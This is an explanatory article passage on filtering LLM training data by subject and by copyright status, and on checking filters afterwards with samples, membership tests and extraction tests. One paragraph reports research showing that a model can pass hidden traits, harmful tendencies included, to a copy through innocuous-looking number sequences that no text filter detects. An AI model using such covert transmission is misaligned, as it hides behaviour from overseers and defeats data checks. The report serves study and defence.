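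Despite those misses, the models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about health, they used medical words but usually used them incorrectly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford calculated how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation about 30-fold, and filtering tokens to cutting it 7,000-fold. Both figures grew with the size of the model, which suggests that larger models do not make up for the filter by learning more from the remaining text.

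Filtering by document and filtering by token gave such different results because useful text is scattered through documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on web pages filtered to be English, learned some French from phrases quoted in those pages. OpenAI found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte corpus, or 0.025 percent. The model translated French into English badly, but well enough to show that it had learned some French.

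### Why legal status is harder than subject

The F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.94 in these experiments don't predict how well a classifier would filter text by legal status. A classifier can recognise a paragraph about inserting a catheter as medical from its words, but a paragraph from a 1952 novel reads the same whether or not somebody renewed the copyright in 1980. The scores also depend on labelled examples. Researchers can label a text's subject by reading it, but to label its legal status they have to research each example, and the answer may still be "undetermined".

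Subject filters can also be overcautious and still leave enough text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much and lost less than a tenth of their documents. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work if they set it to remove more and trained on enough text. But a cautious filter for legal status removes nearly the whole web.

The text that a copyright filter misses also does a different kind of harm from the text that a medical filter misses. A medical filter is meant to keep a model from learning a general skill, which the model builds from many different documents, and removing most of them seems to be enough. A copyright owner cares about one particular text, and the owner's risk depends on how many copies of it remain. A filter that removes 99 percent of protected text could still leave every copy of one novel in the corpus if they are all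 on a site that the filter allows.

Some of these conclusions also apply to filtering by legal status. Filtering before training works better than trying to remove knowledge afterwards. A classifier's F1 score is a weak guide to the filter's effect on the model. Document classifiers with nearly the same F1 score cut one model's margin over chance by a third and brought others down almost to guessing. A filter also has no effect on material that the model receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each biology question, the models did well. Similarly, a model trained only on licensed text can still summarise or repeat a novel that a user pastes into the conversation or that a search tool fetches.

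Both kinds of filter also face a deeper problem, because some of what they target may be inseparable from general knowledge. Anthropic gives this warning about some dual-use abilities (those with both good and harmful uses) in a post about an experimental method for restricting them. The everyday language of a novel is an extreme case of this overlap. A model can learn how to write a detective story from other books, and copyright filters aren't meant to prevent that.

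### Text written by other models

Builders with too little licensed text often add machine-written text, which can bring back what the filter removed. If the model that writes the text has memorized protected passages, it may repeat some of them. This is most likely when someone asks it to write freely about a famous work, and much less likely when it only rewrites a text it has been given.

Van Oort and colleagues drew the line roughly here when they accepted model-generated text only if it rewrote or translated known sources. Even so, about 7.5 billion of the corpus's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, or a fifth, went through models trained on large amounts of uncleared text. The rule limits the risk of recited passages, but the sentences still reflect the style and word choices those models learned from other people's writing.

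In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They made a model favour owls and had it write only sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The method also transferred harmful tendencies, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations. No filter that reads the text could have caught this, because nothing in the numbers refers to owls or to harm.

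The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same weights. It should therefore matter little for a developer like the GPT-NL team, who trained a new model from scratch on text that unrelated models had processed. It matters more for a company that trains successive versions of one model on text written by earlier versions. The experiments transferred preferences and behaviour, not passages from books, so they are not evidence that a model can pass on a memorized novel this way. They do show that a model can learn things from machine-written text that tracing every fact to a lawful source would not reveal.

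### Checking after the fact

Kyrychenko and colleagues list two main gaps in copyright protection for training data, one of which is the lack of tools to verify that filtering worked. Laboratories have some partial checks, but each can be wrong in its own way.

The simplest way to check what a filter missed is to read a random sample of the filtered corpus. Van Oort and colleagues checked 100 documents to see whether their software had replaced all personal information, and found no misses. With 95 percent confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 3 percent of documents contain a miss. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 documents without a miss.

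A person checking a random sample of the corpus can overlook laundered text, and the sample is very unlikely to reveal the filtering errors that lead a model to recite its training data. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 copies of one novel, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 0.3 percent chance of including any of them. A developer can find those copies much more reliably by searching the corpus for sentences from a list of famous works. The developer would have to buy or lawfully borrow a copy of each work, and the search would miss works that are not on the list.

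People outside the laboratory cannot search the corpus, so they use membership tests to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The tests usually check whether the model predicts the text unexpectedly well. They are unreliable for large models, which are trained on most texts only once or a few times. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that several tests did barely better than guessing on models trained on the Pile, a corpus whose contents are public.

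Even a better test would raise many false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 books were in the corpus, a test that detected 40 of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would flag 535 books, 495 of which were not in the corpus. A positive result also cannot show whether the model learned a passage from a pirated copy, a licensed copy or many separate quotations.

Extraction tests make the opposite mistake and can miss text the model was trained on. If a model reproduces a long passage exactly, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on a novel published after its training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had around a one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced, far below their threshold. But failing to extract a book proves very little about whether the model was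 trained on it, because the result depends on the prompt length. About 12.5 percent of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent was with 800-token prompts.

Testing which books a model can recite takes a manageable amount of computing time. Cooper and colleagues used 394 days on a single graphics processor for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three hours for each combination of book and model. A laboratory could test a few thousand famous works before releasing a model and compare the results with those for its next model. This would be a good way to measure what the model can recite, but a poor way to check the filter, because a model can pass the test on a book it was trained on. Pythia 12B would have passed for the first Harry Potter novel, which was in its training data.
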